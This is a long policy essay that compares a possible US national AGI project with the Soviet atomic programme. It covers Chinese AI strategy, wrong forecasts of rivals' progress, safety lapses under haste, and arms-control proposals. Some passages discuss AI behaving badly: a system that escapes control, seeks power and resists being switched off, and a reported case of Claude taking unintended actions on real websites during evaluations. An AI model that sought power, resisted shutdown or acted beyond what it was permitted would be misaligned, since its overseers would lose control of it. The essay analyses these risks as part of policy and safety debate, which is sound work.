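Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also names DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that talk about AGI, and shows that they have much less to spend than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, an average of about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

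The $8.2 billion national AI fund is less than a sixth the size of Alibaba's plan. State banks also lend to the industry, and Beijing has had a separate investment fund for chips since 2014. Still, nobody has found a central budget for AGI.

A policy of spreading AI widely can still be a bid for power. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng compares China's free, open models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", because they build dominance by drawing in foreign developers and poorer countries. Adoption and AGI development also overlap, since data centres that a ministry approves for factories and hospitals can also train frontier models. If Beijing changed its mind about AGI, it could use these data centres, whereas the Soviet atomic programme started with one gram of radium and two lathes.

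### One message abroad, another at home

Chinese officials present AI to foreigners as a shared good. In June 2026, Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" and promoted China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Global Times' *‘AI should not be owned by major countries’* (2026). Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that in November she called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity under the United Nations. A body in which every country has a vote would probably suit China better than one run by the home government of the leading AI companies.

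The fullest statement of the state-media position is the Global Times editorial *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (July 2026). It accepts, with some reservations, a New York Times commentator's suggestion that Americans see AI as a nuclear weapon to be guarded, while the Chinese see it as nuclear energy to be shared and sold. The editorial blames the American view for chip controls and restricted models, and cites Moonshot's open release of Kimi K3 as proof of the Chinese view.

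The editorial is propaganda, but it may also be partly sincere. A country that is behind loses little by being open, so its newspapers would praise sharing whether or not its leaders believed in it. The editorial denies that China releases models because it fails to see their strategic value. Its nuclear comparison is also less reassuring than the writer intends, because a country with a nuclear power industry already has many of the skills needed to build a bomb.

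Writing for a domestic audience is more competitive. In April 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a survey titled *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which places China in the first tier of AI countries and at a "critical window". The next month Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research academy, wrote in the same journal that Xi Jinping had twice led Politburo study sessions on AI and regarded it as a strategic question for China. Both articles show that the leadership very much wants to succeed in AI, but neither shows that it has singled out AGI as the thing to win.

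In November *Qiushi* went further, warning that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist quoted by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slower development, but Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had come closer to doing so in an interview with a People's Daily commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed the interview under the words "Better slow than sorry".

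Beijing mostly replied mildly to American statements in the autumn of 2026. But on 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Before this, Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development, and Amodei had described a Chinese lead as a danger to the United States. So even a proposal to slow down can sound hostile in Beijing if its stated purpose includes staying ahead of China.

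The ministry responded more softly when Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" later that month. It said it attached importance to the new name and respected it, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. Trump's order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it. In response, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that huge American spending had barely raised productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An official who agreed with Jiang would see little reason to copy the Americans, much as Beria once suspected that the bomb was an expensive dead end.

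The Chinese and American governments were talking throughout. Their leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting gives little detail.

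### Is China racing?

Part of the disagreement is about what "racing" means. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a state as racing if its main reason for what it does in frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. A country can build a great deal of AI for other reasons without racing in this sense. They doubt that a race has begun, and they argue that a state can influence whether its rival joins one.

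Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that paper, still held this view in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public conduct that obviously aims at reaching superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" and writes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), he writes that China is instead competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

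The United States may have reacted to a race to AGI that China had not entered. The Wire China reports that the wish to beat China to AGI was an important motive for the Biden administration's chip controls, and that American companies use the same argument when they ask for more power stations and fewer state laws. Such measures can provoke a Chinese response. American restrictions in 2018 and 2019 seem to have helped prompt China's lithography project, the nearest thing it has to a crash programme.

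Amodei believes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could use a lead in AI to dominate democracies militarily. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him and objects that he never says which lead he means or how it would become military power. The objection is fair, and Amodei's claim concerns the effects of a Chinese lead, not whether Beijing is seeking AGI. *American Affairs* is more awkward for those who doubt that China is racing, because it treats Beijing's desire to lead the world in AI as beyond dispute. It suggests that the emphasis on open models and applications may be a sincere bet on a different way of winning. VandeHei thinks both governments believe that the country with the most powerful AI will hold power. Leaders who believed this would start racing for AGI as soon as they decided that AGI was the most powerful kind of AI.

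China might also be racing in secret. Its lithography project ran for about six years before Reuters described it, so Beijing can hide a large technical effort. But an AGI project would be harder to hide, because it would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, which companies would miss, and well-known researchers would stop publishing. Yet in November 2026 Chinese companies were still giving away models close to their best. The state does protect some of the industry, and by April it had halted the acquisition of the AI company Manus, but blocking one sale is far less than taking over the laboratories. Rendall and colleagues have the stronger argument for now, at least about the state. Companies such as Zhipu may well be racing, mostly against each other and American firms.

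### Why this does not measure the marginal response

A muted reaction to Stargate and Genesis is only modest evidence about how China would react to a national AGI project. Beijing could see that Stargate was a private building programme and Genesis a science programme. If government ownership is what would alarm a rival's defence ministry, there has not yet been a case to observe.

The timing also makes it hard to isolate Stargate's effect on China. In the ten days or so around its announcement, the Biden administration issued a new rule on chip exports, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety and threatened new tariffs, and DeepSeek released R1. A Chinese official who asked for more money that February could have cited any of these events. In the Soviet case, Hiroshima was far more important than anything else that happened around the same time.

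The one large change in American effort to learn from is the companies' own spending, which has grown by hundreds of billions of dollars since ChatGPT's release. The Chinese state has not tried to match it. This might mean that China reacts weakly to commercial AI, or that it would like to react but cannot buy the chips. Richardson's equation gives the same low level of effort in either case. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone planning a national project, because China would stop holding back once its own factories could make the chips.

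China has domestic reasons to invest in AI, including an ageing population and a weak housing market, so some of its spending growth would happen with or without an American project. Changes in how the state organises the work are better signs of a reaction, because these domestic pressures would not explain them.

| What to watch | Soviet Union after Hiroshima | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
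| Control | One committee ran everything from ore to bomb | Companies choose their own AGI research |
| Resources | Planners had to meet the bomb's needs first | No known priority for AGI over other uses of chips |
| People | The state reassigned scientists and managers | Researchers change employers and some move abroad |
| Secrecy | Outsiders needed special permission to ask questions | Companies publish many of their best models |
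| Speed | Edict within two weeks | No visible reorganisation after Stargate or Genesis |

Changes to several entries in the last column within a year of an American national project would be good evidence of a Soviet-style reaction, if nothing else of comparable size had happened. An order moving chips from Alibaba and Moonshot to a state laboratory would be especially strong evidence, because it would sacrifice the adoption that Beijing now puts first. A sudden end to open releases would be more ambiguous, since a company might have decided to charge for its models.

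If Chinese companies were still releasing their models, ministries still spending on AI Plus, and diplomats still attending the AI dialogue a year or two after Congress had voted the money, that would be evidence against a reaction. The evidence would be strongest if China had plenty of chips by then and still chose not to use them for a crash programme. It would not rule out other kinds of response. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that, if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort, neither of which would require a Chinese AGI project.

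## Wrong forecasts, neglected safety and failed arms control

A national AGI project would depend on an estimate of how long China would need to match it. American officials had to make the same kind of estimate about the Soviet bomb from 1944 onwards, and most of their estimates were too long. Some also foresaw, before the first Soviet test, how an arms race would affect safety and the chances of a treaty.

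### Four years or twenty

General Groves gave the longest estimate, in testimony published by the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). On 29 November 1945 he told the senators that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to produce a bomb, more likely 20. With open help from the United States, England and Switzerland, which made precision machinery, it would need five to seven years. When the chairman asked whether this was a guess, Groves agreed, but thought nobody had a better basis for guessing. He added that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years, because people who knew some of these countries doubted that their systems produced men brave enough to make the necessary mistakes.

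Groves's reasons for his forecast were mostly industrial. DuPont had used more than 10,000 subcontractors at Hanford, and he thought at least half of them had needed special know-how, which in some cases took over 18 months to acquire. He was right that the plants were the hard part. But the Soviet Union tested its bomb three years and nine months after he spoke, sooner than he had estimated even for a country with open help.

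Other people had come much closer, some of them before Hiroshima.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 1947–48 |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1948–49 |
| Experts advising Stimson | September 1945 | 1949–65 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves, assuming secrecy | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
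| CIA | August 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable |

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, estimated that another country could build an atomic bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The Franck Report, by scientists who wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, estimated that other nations would need "three or four years" after the first demonstration (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years after considering each country's incentives, talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. They thought a rival would not need to steal anything because "there is no essential secret", Time's *World War III Preview* reported.

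Each of these forecasts combined a guess about when the rival would start in earnest with a guess about how long it would then take. Bush and Conant were right about how long it would take. The Soviet bomb came later than they predicted because the crash programme did not begin until August 1945, and it then took four years. Groves was wrong about both the start and the duration. He testified that foreign governments were not yet making a determined effort and were "still talking and still working in their laboratories". Stalin had set up the Special Committee three months before this testimony, and Beria had received the plans of the implosion bomb one month before it.

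Robert Patterson, the acting secretary of war, made the best use of an uncertain forecast by recommending a policy that didn't depend on which expert was right. His September 1945 memorandum to Truman, *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, gave the experts' range of four to twenty years and treated twenty as the outside limit. He argued that the monopoly would end either way, so the government should plan for that and try to prevent an arms race.

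The CIA had three more years of evidence than Groves and did little better. In October 1946 it first estimated that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) observes that more analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate. The test came about ten months before mid-1950, which *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive) calls the earliest "remotely possible" date.

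The analysts had used prewar geological surveys to calculate how much uranium the Soviet Union could mine, and they trusted that figure over everything else. They discounted very strong evidence from East Germany, where one plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to refine about 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a programme of that size, so the programme must be going badly. In a cover note to the July 1949 estimate, the State Department added that there were "not even low grade rumors" of Soviet reactor graphite. Kurchatov had already used hundreds of tons of it in his first reactor.

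Steury offers several explanations, including pride and the analysts' scientific training, which may have made them uneasy with reports from spies. The analysts also based their timetable on the American programme, although the Soviet Union had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. They were also busy, and none of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

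### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Manhattan Project began with the opposite error. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Leo Szilard had helped to write, urging President Roosevelt to act because Germany might build an atomic bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, so the fear was reasonable. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme, so Germany was out of the race for most of the Manhattan Project's existence. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armed forces needed the men and materials.

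The belief that Germany was close to building a bomb persisted long after the war. In 2005, Steury wrote in the CIA's journal that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him, although Heisenberg's group had never even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The race to build the atomic bomb continued after the original reason for it, the threat of a German bomb, had disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that Germany had no significant bomb programme, and was the only scientist on the project to resign for that reason. American intelligence also overestimated Soviet missiles, predicting in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would have hundreds that could reach the United States by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 it could find only four. By then the United States had about forty of its own and was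 building many more.

Groves had overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, and learning the truth may have contributed to his underestimate of the Soviet Union's. He told the senators that foreign governments were approaching the bomb much as Germany had between 1939 and the end of the war, and he seems to have assumed that the Soviet Union would be just as slow.

### Guessing about China

Western forecasts have also both overestimated and underestimated Chinese AI. In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that the United States had in effect already lost the AI contest to China. Thirteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies spent the next year trying to match it. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt said the United States was two or three years ahead. The following January DeepSeek released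 R1, a reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI first showed one.

Both men had reason to be biased, since Chaillan had resigned in frustration at the Pentagon's slowness and Schmidt invested in AI. But a rival's progress is easier to judge now than it was for Groves. He could not examine a Soviet reactor, whereas anyone can download and test the best Chinese open-weight models. Estimates of the gap now range from three to ten months, which is far narrower than the earlier range of four to twenty years.

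It is harder to guess when a rival starts in earnest. If Beijing began a crash programme for AGI, Chinese companies' published models might show no sign of it for some time, and an analyst who extrapolated from them would underestimate China as Groves underestimated the Soviet Union. Counting every Chinese data centre as part of an AGI programme would repeat the Allies' overestimate of Germany's bomb programme.

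*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government-run project include a division to track adversaries' AI progress and prepare plans for events such as a stolen model, a threat of military action or the discovery of an unacceptable risk. This is sensible, but the CIA had collected the evidence about calcium and still got the date of the first Soviet bomb wrong. The division would need permission to contradict the project's managers, who would have an obvious interest in making rivals look threatening.

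Hastings-Woodhouse's other proposals deal with that problem better. She wants the project to keep the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models. At each checkpoint, a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate those risks. She also proposes emergency channels modelled on an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

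Groves would have hated the safety board. He told the senators that if he started again with what he then knew, he could build a bomb in about two years with complete authority, but that outside interference might stretch this to five to ten years. He was thinking of people who kept suggesting better processes, not of safety inspectors, but the manager of a hurried AGI project would probably see a safety board in much the same way.

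### What haste did at Mayak

A senator asked Groves whether a country that disregarded its workers' safety could build a bomb sooner. Groves conceded that it might save some time, but he did not believe anyone could run the plants that way. He said forced labour was useless for anything beyond physical work such as shovelling dirt.

The Soviet Union came close to proving him wrong. Prisoners helped to build Mayak, the plutonium works in the Urals, and employees ran it under conditions that no American plant would have accepted. Early in 1949, corroded tubes forced the operators to shut down the production reactor. They had no second load of uranium, so their superiors ordered them to take out about 39,000 irradiated pieces, sort them and put the sound ones back. The reactor's workers received an average dose of about 940 millisieverts that year, while the usual limit for radiation workers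 today is an average of 20 a year. The average dose at the separation plant in 1951 was higher than the reactor's 1949 average.

Mayak also harmed people outside the plant. Between 1949 and 1956 it discharged about 76 million cubic metres of liquid waste, containing roughly 2.75 million curies of radioactivity, into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from. About 28,000 people lived along the banks, and for years nobody told them why they should stay away from the water.

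Haste explains the decision about the reactor fairly well, because waiting for fresh uranium would have delayed the bomb. It only partly explains the release of waste into the river, because Mayak released most of it in 1950 and 1951, after the first test. The programme was still expanding faster than its waste storage, but secrecy and indifference also contributed to the dumping.

The American project is a rough comparison because it was at least as rushed. Groves testified that its unusual materials had killed nobody before the bomb was used, and one person since. He was not an impartial witness on radiation, since he told the same committee that doctors considered it "a very pleasant way to die". Even so, the American plants exposed their workers to much less radiation than the Soviet plants did. Haste left neither country time to repair things properly, but how much harm followed depended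 on whether the people at risk could object.

### Why close rivals take more risk

Stafford and colleagues (2022) formally modeled what happens to safety when states race for a dangerous technology. According to Hatz, the model combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races, in which a state weighs power against the danger of catastrophe, with features of patent races, in which the first to finish gains most and nobody is sure who that will be. They found that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that investment in safety can increase total risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

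A much simpler example than theirs shows how both results can arise. Suppose a state can deploy a powerful AI system now, with probability d of disaster, or wait until the system is safe. If it deploys now and avoids disaster, it wins, which is worth 1. A disaster costs it D. If it waits, it still wins with probability q, and losing is worth 0. Deploying now is better when

(1 − d) − Dd > q

or, rearranged, when d < (1 − q)/(1 + D).

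Suppose D is 4. A leader that would still win 95 per cent of the time if it waited will deploy only if the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent. A state that would win half the time if it waited will deploy at any chance below 10 per cent. A state with a closer rival accepts more risk because it is more likely to lose the race by waiting.

Now suppose the rivals are evenly matched and safety researchers gradually reduce the danger.

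| Chance of disaster if deployed now | Value of deploying | Value of waiting | Decision | Risk actually taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.40 | 0.50 | Wait | Almost none |
| 8% | 0.60 | 0.50 | Deploy | 8% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.50 | Deploy | 1% |

In the first row, the system is so dangerous that nobody uses it. Research then makes it safe enough to use, which raises the risk people face, and further research lowers that risk again. A state that stops halfway is in the worst position, so this is not an argument against safety research. It does suggest that a government should not treat each improvement in safety as permission to move faster.

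The example assumes that states know d. With AI they would be guessing, and the more optimistic of two rivals would deploy first.

### A danger to the builder

The harm at Mayak fell on workers and villagers and barely affected Stalin, so in the example his D was close to zero. A leader with a D of zero and an even chance of winning would accept any risk of disaster below 50 per cent. An AI system that escaped control, however, could harm the people who ordered it built. Rendall and colleagues regard this as the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races lacked. A state might seek superintelligence to dominate others and end up dominated by it along with everyone else.

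Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, but Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals could produce the rewarded behaviour. A system with slightly wrong goals might still seek power and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost anything. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Others are far less worried. James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can now imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

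The bomb did pose one danger of this kind. Physicists in Germany and the United States wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The Americans were able to calculate before their first test that the reaction would die out, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

Leaders who believed in this danger should be more careful than Stalin was. With D at 19 instead of 4, evenly matched rivals would accept a risk of only 2.5 per cent. The same belief changes the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to advocates of racing. In their matrix, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If racing also carries an expected loss of more than 1 for the racer, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint. This only helps if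 both governments take the danger seriously, because one that considers it science fiction will still act on the original payoffs.

### Are the laboratories cutting corners?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to OpenAI as a company whose safety commitments have weakened. In 2024 it disbanded its team working on controlling superintelligence, which reportedly never received the 20 per cent of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

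More accusations came in 2026. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and does slow down when necessary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither company was acting responsibly. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, an inconvenient precaution for a company in a hurry, but it did so only after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

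Former employees know things that outsiders do not, but those who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. A better test would compare how each laboratory's safety spending and testing time changed as competition grew, but the companies do not publish enough data for that. The evidence shows that some insiders think competition is outweighing safety, but it is too weak to show by how much.

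The laboratories also have a more general defence, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present before rejecting the case for racing. Safety researchers learn most from studying the most capable models, and may soon be able to use those models as researchers. If so, slowing down AI would also slow down safety work. This defence would have been weak at Mayak, where everyone already knew what shielding was for. It is stronger for AI because some safety problems appear only in more capable systems. However, it supports building a capable model and then studying it, and a close race leaves the least time for study.

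### The offer Moscow refused

As early as September 1944, Bush warned Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that if Britain and the United States kept the bomb to themselves, the Soviet Union might make extraordinary efforts to build its own. He and Conant proposed a free exchange of scientific information, under an international body with access to every laboratory and plant. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

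A year later Stimson came to favor approaching Moscow directly, and Patterson supported him in his memorandum to Truman. The United States might offer to stop making and developing bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union promised the same, and might also lock away the bombs it had. It would keep the details of their design secret.

Instead, the Truman administration took a far more elaborate plan to the United Nations. It began as a report by a group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public power administrator. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, and it allowed the United States to disclose what it knew "by progressive stages". According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.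 Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present it that June, added penalties for violators and insisted that no great power be able to veto them.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs in steps, each following a new stage of international control. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet diplomats argued that negotiations could not be fair while Washington could use its monopoly to force terms on others. The United States would not disarm first because it was rapidly withdrawing its soldiers from Europe and feared the Soviet army there. The Department of Energy notes that American officials never considered concessions on the plan's main structure. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on the plan on 31 December 1946, and the talks achieved nothing more.

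Moscow had good reason to see the plan as preserving an American advantage. Until all the stages were complete, the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union was subject to inspections. Even if Washington eventually destroyed every bomb, its scientists would still have known how to build another. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that the Soviet counterproposal was not sincere either, since Moscow knew the Americans would refuse it. Stalin had by then been funding a crash programme for over a year and may well have rejected any offer, but the terms of this one made it easy for him to refuse.

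Groves's long forecast made matters worse by weakening the reason to negotiate. He believed the bomb would give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage. Someone who expects to hold a monopoly for 20 years has little reason to trade it away, while someone who expects to lose it in four should be keen to do so before it loses its bargaining value.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. Hatz reports their view that this was a rare period when serious people considered giving up a monopoly, but that distrust, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics eroded that willingness. Boudreaux and colleagues, also reviewed by Hatz, contrast the Baruch Plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once both superpowers could destroy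 each other.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that narrower, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and applies this to superintelligence. Nuclear control later took roughly this narrower form, with a much weaker international agency taking on inspections from 1957.

### Offers from a leader in AI

An American government that offered to freeze AI development at current levels would be asking China to accept second place. If it also demanded inspections first and promised to relax its chip controls later, it would meet the same objection the Soviet Union made to the Baruch Plan. For the offer to be credible, the United States would have to make a concession first, such as supplying chips, giving access to its best models or halting its largest training runs.

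The objection would be weaker in one way than in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb. China already has models a few months behind the best American ones, so a freeze would leave it only slightly behind. But if both governments expected an intelligence explosion, even a few months' lead might look decisive, and the side that was ahead might find it hard to stop.

Inspecting AI development would be difficult in ways that Groves foresaw for atomic energy. He told the senators that inspectors would have to look into every laboratory, commercial secret and blackboard, and that any inspector he trusted would remain loyal to his own country. He also agreed that inspection would become hopeless once civilians everywhere were using atomic energy, because the same materials served both civilian and military purposes. Civilian use of AI became widespread before anyone had agreed on a treaty. Inspectors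 could probably limit the biggest training runs, because large data centres are easier to find than blackboards, but they would struggle to stop a laboratory from improving its algorithms.

Cooperation on safety would demand less. In a study that Hatz summarises, Ding finds that the United States shared some nuclear safety methods with its rivals, but that sharing the more complex ones required a great deal of trust because explaining them exposed secrets. Stafford and colleagues' paradox also applies here, because sharing safety methods with a close rival could lead both sides to deploy sooner unless they also agreed on how safe a system must be.

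### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

The end of the American monopoly did not make Washington more willing to stop. On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb.

Truman's scientific advisers had recommended against building the hydrogen bomb. A committee chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, argued in October 1949 that the existing bombs were enough to deter an attack. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the new weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country that cheated would eventually have to test its bomb and the United States would detect the explosion. When Truman met the officials who were to settle the matter, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen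 bomb. They said yes, and the meeting ended within minutes.

Soviet physicists had been working on a fusion bomb since at least 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin and Beria would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. He knew the men and was probably right. But the first American fusion test took place in November 1952 and Stalin died four months later, so after a modest delay his successors would have been the ones deciding how to respond.

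Fermi and Rabi's proposal is the part of this episode that applies least well to AI, because a laboratory could exceed a limit on AI capabilities without running any test that outsiders would detect.

### Proposals to pace AI

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called in September for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger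 model to help build the next one.

Ord's work on intelligence explosions shows that growth cannot become infinitely fast if each step takes some minimum time. A 60-day waiting period would set such a minimum by law, so a much stronger model could help build the next at most six times a year. It would also give researchers time to study each model before its successor arrived, which the laboratories' defence of speed requires.

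Unlike the Baruch Plan, these domestic rules would not require China to accept inspectors or a permanent second place, so China would have nothing to refuse. But China would not have to wait either, and a 90-day delay is about as long as the lead that the best American models on sale had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. The actual setback would be smaller, because companies could still sell the stronger model during the wait and because followers who copy the leader would slow down too. Even so, a government that had justified a national AGI project by the need to beat China would find that setback hard to defend.

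David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected to the November plan on other grounds, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is fair, since large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. But it doesn't defeat the case for the waiting period, which would restrict the companies with the strongest models most. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, trusts the companies less, and in October he urged employees who put safety first to leave them.

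The signatories of the July letter came closer to what Bush and Conant wanted in 1944, because they asked for ways to verify an agreement before one had been made. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a national project develop ways to verify limits on AI, possibly through controls built into the chips. A leader could then offer to slow down if its rival did too, and the rival could check that the leader had kept its word. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection from the start, while the United States disarmed only at the end. A pacing agreement that China could verify from the first day would be a better offer.
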